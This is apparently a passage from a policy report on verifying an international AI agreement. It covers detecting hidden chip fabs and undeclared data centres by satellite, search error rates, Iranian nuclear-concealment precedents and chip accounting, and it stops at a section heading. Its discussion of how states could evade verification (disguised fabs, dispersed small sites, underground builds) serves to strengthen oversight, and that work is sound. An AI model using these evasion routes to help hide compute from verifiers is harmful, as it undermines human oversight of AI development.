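In advanced packaging, a manufacturer mounts logic and memory dies side by side on a base with very fine wiring. This also happens in cleanrooms, but it takes fewer and coarser steps than making the dies, so a packaging plant should need less gas, exhaust treatment and power, and would be easier to mistake for an ordinary electronics factory. It also costs less to build. *Американские санкции не способны остановить Китай* (Dexter, 2026) reports plans for a $1.15 billion advanced packaging plant in China, whereas Micron expects to spend about $24 billion on its Singapore fab over ten years.

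TSMC has announced that its Arizona campus will include six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. An analyst could use that plan to label the buildings as they go up. On a campus without a published plan, the packaging plants might be hard to identify.

### Whether a state could hide a fab

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a fab for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years. They argue this in only a few lines, but the way fabs obtain their machines gives it a good deal of support.

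Chipmaking machines come from a few suppliers, who would notice a large new customer. Patel and colleagues estimated that the fabs they link to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, which would make them, as a group, the world's fourth-largest buyer. Fabs also need suppliers after the machines arrive. McGuire (2025) told Congress that advanced Chinese fabs still receive essential tools, components and servicing from American allies. Patel and colleagues think a complete cut-off would leave existing Chinese fabs severely handicapped, if not inoperable, within six months.

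A small fab would not be proportionately easier to build, because even a line that processed very few wafers would need at least one of each of the many types of machine.

A hidden line could still make a significant number of chips. If it processed 100 wafers a month, all for the Ascend 950, and half the dies worked, it would produce 42,000 chips a year. Epoch AI rates each at about half an H100, so that would be about 21,000 H100-equivalents, provided the operator could also obtain the memory and packaging. Tsai and Li report that Huawei has ten research sites in three cities and that many analysts believe they can support limited production. A line inside a known research centre seems a more realistic danger than a secret fab in a remote area.

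Chinese chipmakers are already becoming less dependent on foreign suppliers. More than half the equipment in YMTC's third fab comes from Chinese companies, according to CNews. Tsai and Li relay The Elec's claim that one SwaySure fab uses only Chinese machines. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) refers to reports that a Chinese deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine has entered mass production. SMIC uses DUV, an older technology, to make its 7-nanometre chips by printing fine patterns in several passes. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce more advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

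Huawei can make AI chips without EUV machines, so ASML's monopoly on those machines is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. The chips are less powerful, but that matters less if developers learn to train dangerous systems with less computing. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that simpler covert fabs would then become feasible. They add that such a fab would still be larger and easier to find than the data centres verifiers would have to look for by then, so the search for data centres would fail first.

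Their argument is about hiding a whole fab, but the Chinese cases suggest that it is much easier to hide what a visible fab is for. Patel and colleagues point out that a company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Satellites could show that every large fab was on the register while one of them, labelled as a maker of car electronics, was making AI chips.

### Confirming a halt in production

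Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting chip production as a last resort if verifiers cannot track new chips reliably. They consider a halt feasible because so few plants are involved. Confirming it by satellite would be harder.

A fab that has stopped making chips may keep many of its systems running. The operator has to keep filtering the air and controlling the temperature, or the cleanroom will become contaminated and may take weeks to recover. Many machines keep their vacuum pumps on for similar reasons. The fans, chillers and exhaust stacks outside would therefore stay at least partly active.

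Stopping production should still reduce the heat. Greg Jackson, director of facilities at TSMC Arizona, says in AZ Big Media's *Here's how TSMC Arizona is committing to environmental stewardship* that the production line needs most of the site's electricity and that the plant gives off waste heat. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether thermal images can distinguish an idle fab from a busy one.

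A complete shutdown, including the cleanroom's air supply, would be easier to confirm because the stacks would go cold and the cooling-tower fans would stop, but it would be far more expensive to reverse. The parties would have to choose between a halt that satellites have some chance of verifying and one that lets the owners restart quickly.

An agreement would also have to define when a halt begins. Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes five months from the start of its wafer to completion. If the agreement banned only starting new wafers, lorries could still leave the packaging plant with new AI chips months after the agreed date without any breach. A ban on shipments would take effect sooner, but a fab could keep stockpiling unfinished chips.

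If the halt applied only to AI chips, satellites would be almost useless for verifying it. SMIC makes Huawei's phone processors and AI chips with the same 7-nanometre class of process, so it could stop making AI chips and keep making phone processors in the same building. Verifiers would need inspectors inside to check which chips were on the wafers.

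## Searching for undeclared data centres

A verifier could list every advanced chip factory on one page, but data centres are far more numerous. The market research firm 451 Research has more than 13,000 known data centres in its database, spread over 130 countries. A verifier would have to distinguish an undeclared AI site from these and from a much larger number of warehouses, factories and offices.

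Errors in measuring a declared site are usually a matter of degree, but a search can miss a data centre entirely or wrongly flag an ordinary building as one (a false positive). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If analysts flag every building with fans on the roof, they will miss very few data centres but have more buildings than they can check. Flagging only perfect matches shortens the list but may exclude the site they are looking for.

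Mistakes in a search are also harder to correct than mistakes about a declared site. The owner of a declared site will probably object if an analyst overestimates its power, but the owner of an undeclared site has every reason to keep quiet if the analyst misses it.

### Narrowing down a country

The cheapest way to search a large country is in stages, with each stage shortening the list for the next, more expensive one.

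The first stage uses free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites. At 10 metres per pixel, one complete picture of China has about 96 billion pixels. Software can compare pictures from different months and flag newly cleared land and large new roofs. It can't distinguish a data centre from a warehouse at that resolution, but it can rule out forests, fields and decades-old buildings.

Searchers could shorten the list further by starting near high-voltage power lines, since large data centres need a lot of electricity and most take it from the grid. They would need a good map of the lines, and making one can be a large project. Development Seed, a mapping company, searched satellite images for high-voltage towers on behalf of the World Bank. The towers were recognisable only at about 50 cm per pixel, so the company had to handle tens of millions of images for each country, and even downloading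 them was a serious computing problem.

In the second stage, analysts order sharper images of the remaining candidates and look for cooling units, generators and a substation. If there were 10,000 candidates and each image cost $1,000, this stage would cost $10 million, a small fraction of the price of imaging all of China.

The third stage uses other records, such as building permits, company filings and news reports, to confirm what a building is and who owns it. If a government publishes few such records, verifiers would need intelligence sources or an inspection.

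Researchers have already searched the whole world for other structures, such as solar and wind farms. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), which maps both, mentions an earlier global survey of solar installations that processed 550 terabytes of images, using a million hours of ordinary processor time and 20,000 hours on graphics chips. A cluster of 100 graphics chips could complete those 20,000 hours in about eight days, so computing power would not stop a government. The human work is harder to speed up. According to *Global Renewables Watch*, a model that works across the world's landscapes needs a large and varied set of labelled examples, and somebody then has to filter out the false positives. Data centres are also harder to identify than solar farms, because few other things look like solar farms.

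### How Epoch AI found the Mississippi sites

Epoch AI usually works in almost the opposite order, starting from a company announcement, news report, database or social media post and then using images to find the exact location.

Epoch AI first learned of the Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, from The New York Times. Its researchers then searched Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images of the county by eye and recognised the data centres from their resemblance to a known site in Indiana. When images alone do not lead to a site, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents that give a more precise address.

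In Mississippi, the newspaper had already narrowed the search to Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly one five-thousandth of the United States. The researchers also knew that the owner was Amazon, so they knew what kind of building to look for. Their success is good evidence that people can search one county by eye, but not that they can search a whole country.

Epoch AI came closer to finding sites from images alone in New Albany, Ohio. While searching a business park there for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre, its researchers found Amazon and Microsoft data centres they had not known about. However, they already expected to find a data centre in that area. Epoch AI notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fibre networks, so the areas around known sites are a sensible place to start. Searching those areas would be less useful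 if the owner had chosen the location to avoid notice.

Most of Epoch AI's leads on data centres come from people who have already written about a site, so the sites were less secret than 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* makes them sound. There might be no such leads to an undeclared site under an AI agreement.

Verifiers would also have to remove the declared sites from their list of candidates, which would require accurate locations. The Federation of American Scientists names several public directories of data centres, including Baxtel and Data Center Map, and warns that their completeness and accuracy vary. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* describes the problems its researchers met when they checked listed sites against overhead images. Addresses could be out of date or belong to a different building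 on the same campus, and some new data centres might not appear in the images at all. The researchers could examine each location closely because they had satellite and aerial images with what they describe as a resolution of 3 cm in the United States. Verifiers would rarely have images that sharp. If they put a declared site in the wrong place, they could mistake the real building for a violation.

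### Automated detection

The Federation calls automatic detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present". It would need many training images and an accurate model. The model would also have to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings, which the Federation considers a separate difficulty.

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a program for identifying data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample with a capacity above 10 MW but missed the four smaller sites, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones.

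They acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis. They do not give the number of sites above 10 MW, which makes a great deal of difference. Suppose the classifier misses a fraction *m* of all large sites. The chance that it finds every one of *n* sites is then:

(1 − m)^n

If Clymer tested ten large sites, the classifier could miss 26 per cent of all such sites and still have a one in twenty chance of finding all ten. If he tested 30, it could miss about 10 per cent and have the same chance of finding them all. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, he would have needed to test about 300 large sites without a miss. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW.

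The result for small sites is just as uncertain, because a classifier that finds half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not report the classifier's false positives either. Its perfect record above 10 MW therefore does not show that it can tell data centres from other buildings, since a program that labelled every building a data centre would have the same record. They also do not say how Clymer chose his sites. If he took them from public lists, they were probably better known and easier to recognise than an undeclared site would be.

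His result could be right without contradicting the Federation's doubts, because recognising a data centre in a picture of one is much easier than finding one in pictures of a whole country.

General tools for searching satellite images have improved a good deal. Earth Index, from the non-profit Earth Genome, covers the planet with 3.2 billion tiles, according to *The entire planet is now searchable with Earth Index* (Strong, 2025). An AI model converts the Sentinel-2 images of each place into a list of 384 numbers that represent patterns such as vegetation and buildings. Earth Genome's *Visualizing a Planet of Embeddings* reports that users can search these lists by picking one place and asking for others with similar numbers, or by training a classifier. In November 2026 Earth Genome released a trial version of a monthly search for changes in a landscape, which *Embeddings for all* lists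 among its recent work.

Earth Genome has used Earth Index to find illegal gold mines in the Amazon. Its *How AI can decode the Earth’s “Genome”* reports that the data led to numerous investigations and was used in criminal proceedings against a mining company. This shows that undeclared activity can be found over a vast area, but a data centre is harder to spot than a mine because its pale roof may be surrounded by similar roofs, while a mine exposes brown ground in green forest.

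Google DeepMind (2025) has a similar tool, AlphaEarth Foundations, which combines optical images, laser measurements of height and other data into one summary of each place for each year. One use the company suggests is observing new construction. Annual summaries would be slow, but most large data centres take long enough to build that they would appear in at least one before opening.

Nobody seems to have published a test of either tool on data centres. Both could help with the first stage of a search, though analysts would still need sharper images to check the results. Even if Earth Index wrongly flagged only one tile in a million, a worldwide search would produce 3,200 false alarms.

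People outside governments and technology companies can now do some of the groundwork. In February 2026 the Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking*, organised by environmental groups, offered the public training in free software for acquiring and processing satellite images.

### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment at data centres of three sizes to explain why small ones are hard to find. The table gives their figures, including the share of American commercial buildings that have similar equipment.

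| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 10 MW | 1 MW | 100 kW |
| Typical cooling | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Small packaged air conditioners |
| Buildings with similar equipment | Towers on 43% of those above 18,500 m² and 3% of the rest | Central chillers on 3% | Packaged units on 43% |
| Data centres worldwide of at least this power | 335 to 1,325 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

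The computing equipment for 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 MW, and few buildings that small need so much cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think an analyst could recognise an array of towers beside such a building as an anomaly.

The percentages support this less well than they seem to. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, almost all in the smaller group, so 3 per cent comes to roughly 175,000 buildings with a cooling tower. The group ranges from corner shops to buildings of 18,000 square metres, and towers are presumably more common among the larger ones. An analyst would have to rely on the number and size of the towers, for which Koopmanschap and Barten give no comparable statistics. If the same 10 MW of equipment stood in a corner of a 20,000-square-metre factory,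 the towers would be unremarkable, because nearly half of commercial buildings that large have them.

A search in stages might discard a small data centre before anyone ordered the sharper image that would show its cooling towers. A 2,000-square-metre roof covers only 20 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so a first stage that looked for large roofs would reject it. Keeping every roof of that size would send an enormous number of ordinary buildings to the next stage. The practical lower limit for a nationwide search may therefore be well above 10 MW, perhaps closer to the 50 to 100 MW at which the Federation starts its own study.

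A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and medium-sized offices, and does not need cooling towers. Central chillers are as uncommon as cooling towers on smaller buildings, at 3 per cent in both cases, but the buildings that have them account for 19 per cent of commercial floor space. A typical 300-ton chiller removes about 1 MW of heat, so a site of this size might have only one or two, which makes it harder to recognise.

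A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with a few ordinary air-conditioning units outside. Packaged units of this kind serve 43 per cent of American commercial buildings, or about two and a half million. Koopmanschap and Barten find no distinctive sign of a data centre this small. Better satellites would not help much, because a sharp image would show a container with air conditioning, and many site offices look the same.

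Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. The local utility would notice the steady demand of a 10 MW data centre, but paper mills, chip factories and bitcoin mines have steady demand too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. At 100 kW, a data centre would be one of millions of medium-sized customers.

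Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half its peak rate could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10^24 operations in just over a day. A site with 100 would need about four months.

More efficient chips will make small sites more capable. At the efficiency Epoch AI forecasts for Google's Omaha site in 2028, 10 MW could support nearly 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. A site just too small for satellites to find could then do more than twice as much computing.

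### A thousand false alarms

Even accurate software will produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose a search covers 100,000 candidate buildings, 20 of which are undeclared data centres. If the software detects 95 per cent of data centres and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other buildings, it will flag 19 undeclared data centres and about 1,000 other buildings.

The software will find 19 of the 20 undeclared sites. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 99,980 buildings, which is about 1,000. Only 19 of the 1,019 flagged buildings are undeclared data centres, so a flagged building has a 98 per cent chance of being a false alarm.

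A second test can improve this greatly if it makes different mistakes. The table shows the effect of adding a second test that is as accurate as the first, and of adding one that misclassifies half the buildings the first test misclassified.

| | Undeclared sites left | Other buildings left | Share that are undeclared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| After one test | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
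| After a second, independent test | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| After a second test with shared mistakes | 18 | 500 | 3.5% |

Twenty-eight buildings are few enough for inspectors to visit. Five hundred and eighteen probably are not.

Making the second test independent of the first is therefore worth more than a small gain in accuracy, but it is hard to do. If the first test looked for cooling units in optical images and the second looked for warm cooling units in thermal images, a large cold store could cause a false alarm in both. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, which they describe as independent. But hospitals, hotels and supermarkets appear on both their list of buildings with chillers like those of data centres and their list of customers with a similarly steady demand for power, which suggests that the two sources are not independent. Electricity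 records would still remove many false alarms, but fewer than 99 per cent of them.

Ordinary cloud data centres are even harder to rule out. If 500 of the 100,000 candidates were ordinary data centres, the software would flag about 475 of them, and sharper images would only confirm that they were data centres. Searchers could remove most of these at the start if parties had to register all large data centres, whatever their purpose, but none of them if the register covered only AI sites.

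Lowering the rate of false positives usually helps more than raising the detection rate. In this example, improving detection from 95 to 99 per cent would find less than one extra site, while reducing false positives from 1 to 0.1 per cent would remove 900 false alarms. But every extra test a candidate must pass rejects some real sites. After three tests that each detect 95 per cent of real sites, about 17 of the 20 would remain.

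The arithmetic also applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a verifier thinks there is an even chance that a country has one undeclared site, and two independent tests together would detect it 90 per cent of the time. If the verifier checks every candidate and finds nothing, the chance that the site exists falls from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. This is useful reassurance only if the 90 per cent figure is right. The true figure could be far lower for a site much smaller than those used to test the software, and an empty search would then be very weak evidence that no such site exists.

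### Epoch AI's share of the world's computing

Epoch AI's database of data centres is the best public record of how much AI computing a group outside government can locate. It launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that customers had received worldwide. Epoch AI put that share at about 15 per cent. Its estimate had risen to 44 per cent by 16 September 2026, when the database covered 86 sites, and was 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database may therefore leave out 21 to 70 per cent of the world's AI computing.

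The first 13 sites added more than one percentage point each on average, and the next 73 added about 0.4 of a point each. This comparison is rough, because the older sites and the world total both grew in the meantime, but it suggests that much of the missing capacity is in smaller sites. Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing, and that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database.

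The 46 per cent is not an estimate of the share of undeclared computing that a government could find, because Epoch AI does not try to list every site. It generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and mostly gives priority to the largest. Some of the missing capacity may be in well-known buildings that its researchers have not yet studied. They also estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost and reconstruct its timeline, which takes much longer than recording a location. A government could employ far more analysts, use its own reconnaissance satellites and combine the images with intercepted communications or informants.

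In other respects Epoch AI has had an easier task than a verifier would. It works mostly on the United States, where permits and company announcements are plentiful. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which displays Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites were in China. It attributes this to the limits of open sources and says the figure does not measure where companies are building. If the most important undeclared sites were in countries that publish little, a search there might find a smaller share of sites than Epoch AI has found worldwide.

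Verifiers could estimate how many data centres they had missed by having two teams search the same province separately, a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 data centres, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. The teams have found 46 different sites between them, so about four remain to be found. The estimate will be too low if some sites are hard for both teams to find, because they will tend to miss the same ones.

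Sales records also give an idea of how much is left to look for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Searchers who know the owner know whose announcements to read and whose building designs to look for, as in Mississippi, although they still have to find the location. They would lack this help for the hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, that have no known owner.

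## Sites built to avoid notice

Clymer's program and Epoch AI's researchers were looking for data centres that nobody had tried very hard to hide, but a state breaking an AI agreement probably would try to conceal its sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers cannot rule out such a state hiding sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They rate satellites as partly effective against a concealed site of 100,000 and ineffective against one of 10,000. A site of 100,000, running at half its peak rate, could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours.

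Koopmanschap and Barten did not test this. They call active concealment "under-investigated" and attach a large uncertainty to what is possible, so their range is closer to an admission of ignorance than to a measurement. There seems to be no public case of a state hiding a large AI data centre. The nearest evidence comes from secret nuclear plants, and above all from two that Iran built to enrich uranium, at Natanz and Fordow. (Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Iran does it in centrifuges, which are fast-spinning machines.)

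### How Natanz came to light

The Carnegie Endowment (2003) dates the start of construction at Natanz to about 2000. Most people first heard of the site in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), held a press conference. Jeffrey Lewis argues in *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) that the group was passing on second-hand information and wrongly described the site as a plant for producing nuclear fuel.

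Lewis relies on a December 2002 report in a trade journal, in which Western officials said that American analysts had suspected the site for about a year, partly because of reconnaissance images and partly because of information about what Iran was buying. About six months before the report, the United States had given the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which assigned a few staff to check them against commercial satellite images. The head of the IAEA confirmed the timing of the tip-off, which is useful because intelligence officials have an obvious motive for claiming that they knew all along.

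Human sources probably helped the analysts interpret what they saw. Lewis cites a book in which Ron Suskind reports that American intelligence had recruited a member of the Khan network, a smuggling ring that sold nuclear technology, and left him in place to identify its customers. If so, the analysts had reason to expect a centrifuge plant before they interpreted two large holes in the ground. The opposition group's source is still disputed. Lewis thinks somebody leaked the American findings to the group, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* mentions a widespread belief that the information came from Israeli intelligence.

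Commercial images of the site became public only after the press conference. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (2003) describes how Albright and Hinderstein's think tank, the Institute for Science and International Security, used the group's crude directions to find a September 2002 image in a company's archive. It showed two halls under construction below ground level, each about 190 metres by 170. Allowing a square metre per centrifuge, they estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000. Press reports at the time gave a planned figure of 5,000, which Albright and Hinderstein thought might be an interim goal.

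Unlike the opposition group, the public analysts identified the plant's purpose correctly. They were also lucky with the date, because by February 2003 a roof almost covered the smaller underground building beside the halls, and the State Department had already said that Iran was covering some of the structures with earth. Iran acknowledged the site that month, according to Iran Watch's *Natanz*.

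Natanz was a large target. A 2,000-square-metre building for 10,000 H100-equivalents would cover about a sixteenth of the area of one of its halls.

### Three years of watching Fordow

The tunnels at Fordow, in a mountain near Qom, appeared in commercial images years before anyone announced their purpose. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) reproduces an image from June 2004 that shows two covered entrances and a heap of excavated earth. Iran had many tunnels on military bases, so these did not stand out.

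The first clue to Iran's secret enrichment plant at Fordow came in 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain there, according to Ghosh in *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*. Satellite images then showed extensive digging. But Fordow was one of several suspect sites under observation, officials say in Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a reprint from the Guardian. American, British and French agencies did not agree that it was an enrichment plant until the summer of 2009. The CIA's director credited "multiple sources" without naming them, so outsiders cannot tell how much the images contributed. Iran admitted to the plant that September, apparently after learning that it was no longer secret.

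Once the location was public, old images became useful for checking what Iran said about the site. Iran told the IAEA that construction had begun in the second half of 2007. Brannan found no sign of renewed work in an image from 10 June 2006, but one from 17 June 2007 showed building materials near the entrances. That is only two weeks before the earliest start date consistent with Iran's account. Brannan's stronger argument is that the quantity of material suggests work had started weeks or months earlier.

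Brannan could not tell from the images whether Iran had dug the original tunnels for enrichment, and he asked Iran for documents that would settle it. The answer came from documents that Israeli intelligence stole in 2018, fourteen years after the image of the two entrances was taken. According to FDD (2019), an American think tank, they show that Iran's earlier nuclear weapons programme planned to enrich uranium to weapons grade at the site. As far as FDD could determine, neither Western intelligence nor the IAEA had known this.

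### Watching the surface above a tunnel

Since 2020 Iran has been building inside Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz. It said at the time that the site would hold a centrifuge factory. Analysts therefore knew where to look and what Iran claimed to be doing, but they had difficulty following the work because they could not see it.

Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. From the images, the researchers dated the start of construction to between 30 August and 14 September 2020. The number of vehicles then rose ninefold in three months and fell the following spring. Because of this drop, and because Iran had hardened the roads and built a new car park, the researchers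 concluded that the main construction was largely over and that the factory could open in 18 to 24 months.

That forecast had the work ending between late 2022 and mid-2023. But *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) finds more construction at the mountain in 2026 than in any earlier year. Iran may have enlarged its plans, in which case the forecast could have been reasonable for the original factory. Either way, the vehicle counts were much better at dating the start of the work than at predicting its end.

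The site's purpose is no clearer. An earlier analysis by CSIS, the Washington think tank that published Bermudez's study, offers three possible explanations: the factory Iran announced, a larger site that would also replace destroyed metalworking facilities, or a secret enrichment plant. All three would produce similar traffic outside. ABP Live's *Iran's Nuclear Site Sees Construction Surge Days After Trump Strike Threat* reports that the newer study could neither confirm nor rule out Israeli claims that Iran had moved centrifuges into the mountain. Iran's president has said, correctly, that satellite images cannot establish what is happening there. He called for inspectors to visit, but his government has not let them in.

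Analysts could date the digging of an underground data centre in the same way, but they would have as much trouble identifying it. Scher and Thiergart warn that some detection methods may not, on their own, distinguish a data centre from other underground construction. They suggest adding human sources, analysis of the power grid and intercepted communications. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) that an underwater data centre would be easier to detect during construction than in operation, and that states are less likely to build one than to hide a site on land.

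### How long discovery takes

Commercial images can now reveal construction within a year, as a newer Iranian site shows. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports on tunnels near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security publicised them in November 2026, almost a year after the first visible work. One outside analyst thinks they could be a missile base, while the institute says it cannot rule out a nuclear purpose.

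| | Natanz | Fordow | Behjatabad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | About 2000 | June 2006 to June 2007, in tunnels begun in 2002 | December 2025 |
| First known government suspicion | About the end of 2001 | 2006 | Not public |
| Public disclosure | August 2002 | September 2009 | November 2026 |
| Evidence of purpose | Images, purchases and perhaps an informant | Several sources, mostly undisclosed | None conclusive |

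Foreign governments identified Natanz and Fordow before either plant had enriched any uranium, partly because such plants take a long time to equip. Large data centres are usually completed in 18 to 30 months. If verifiers needed three years to become confident about one, as the CIA did with Fordow, it could already have been running for 6 to 18 months.

The Iranian cases also can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many secret sites were never found. Iran is an unusually favourable place to look, since foreign agencies already suspected it of hiding an enrichment programme and Behjatabad lies between two of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world.

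### Counting the chips instead

Verifiers can also approach the problem from the other end, by working out how many chips are available to fill a hidden site:

Upper limit on hidden chips = chips produced − chips traced to known owners

Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million chips have been produced and 15.7 million traced, so a hidden cluster could contain at most 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million, which they take as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster.

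The 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten report for China is probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. It also puts Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, which fits the 1.12 million figure.

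A limit of 4.5 million H100-equivalents is very loose. It is about four times the capacity of Colossus 2 and would allow 45 hidden sites with 100,000 each. Even a limit of one million would allow ten. The calculation can therefore rule out a secret programme with as much computing power as Google, but not the sites that worry Koopmanschap and Barten.

The limit is also sensitive to small errors, because it is the difference between two large estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the production figures on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. If true production were 10 per cent higher and the traced figure stayed the same, the limit would rise from 4.5 million to 6.5 million, and if production were 10 per cent lower, it would fall to 2.5 million. The real error may be smaller, because Epoch AI estimates many owners' holdings as shares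 of total sales, so an error in the total would move both figures in the same direction.

Most untraced chips are probably in ordinary use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names only the largest cloud companies and one AI developer, and groups all other owners outside China under "Other". A small cloud company that bought its chips openly would be in that category. The 1.12 million for China also count as untraced, because Epoch AI has not divided them among companies there. Other chips may be waiting in a server assembler's warehouse, since manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be the assembler.

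The opposite mistake, treating hidden chips as accounted for, is more dangerous. Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips, not where they are, so a chip traced to an owner may still be in an undeclared site. If a government hid a data centre with the help of a well-known company, the chips there could be among the 15.7 million that the calculation subtracts. A safe limit would subtract only chips whose location verifiers had confirmed. Epoch AI's public database of data centres covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing, so more than half is unlocated on public evidence.

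Smuggling causes a similar problem, since the first buyer on record may no longer have the chips. Epoch AI leaves smuggled chips out of its figure for China and cites an estimate that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s there in 2024. It doubts that the total could reach millions. But if most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s, they could nearly fill a site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range.

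Despite these faults, chip accounting is useful as a second test because its errors differ from those of a satellite search. Disguising a building does not change the record of how many chips the factories made. Chip accounting would also become more accurate under an agreement that required owners to declare where their chips were.

### Many small sites

Dispersal would weaken satellite evidence even without any disguise. Suppose a state divided 100,000 H100-equivalents equally among 100 sites. Each would need about 1 MW and have chillers like those of a hospital or a supermarket. If verifiers had a chance *p* of recognising any one site, independently of the others, their chance of finding at least one of *n* would be:

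1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* were only 1 per cent, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100 sites. On average, though, they would find just one, with a hundredth of the computing capacity. A 63 per cent chance of finding a single large site would be much more useful, because finding it would reveal all of the capacity. Finding one small site might prove a violation, if the agreement's threshold was low enough, but it would reveal little about the violation's scale.

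Even 1 per cent may be optimistic for images alone. In the United States, about 175,000 commercial buildings have central chillers, and analysts would have to pick out the data centres among them. The chances of finding each site may not be independent either. If all 100 sites shared an unfamiliar design, analysts could miss every one, but if they identified one, they could use it as a template for finding the rest.

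Koopmanschap and Barten expect this problem to grow, because better chips and training methods that need less communication between machines will let the same work run in smaller places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* asks verifiers to rule out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as well as hidden data centres. Its main methods include whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, and it counts satellite images among the less robust supplements to them.

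Dispersal does less damage to those other kinds of evidence. A hundred small sites need as many chips as one large site with the same total capacity, so the production records would not change. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, each small site would employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. But the whole network would probably involve more people than a single large site, and any of them might talk. If one of them gave verifiers an address, a satellite image could show whether the building had enough cooling to make the claim plausible.

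## Who takes the images, and whether others accept them

A satellite image that convinces one government may not convince another, especially if a rival took it. Verifiers of an AI agreement could get images from the parties' own satellites, from commercial companies or from an international body. An accused state would have different reasons for rejecting images from each source.

| | A state's own satellites | Commercial companies | An international body |
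|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to photograph | The state's intelligence agencies | The company and its customers, within the terms of its licence | The body's staff, within their mandate and budget |
| Who sees the images | The state and any allies it chooses | Anyone who can pay, unless the company or its government withholds them | The staff, and member states if the rules allow |
| Why an accused state might reject them | A rival took them and won't release the originals | The company depends on a rival government for its licence and some of its income | The staff bought them from a rival's companies or acted on a rival's tip |

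### The bargain of 1972

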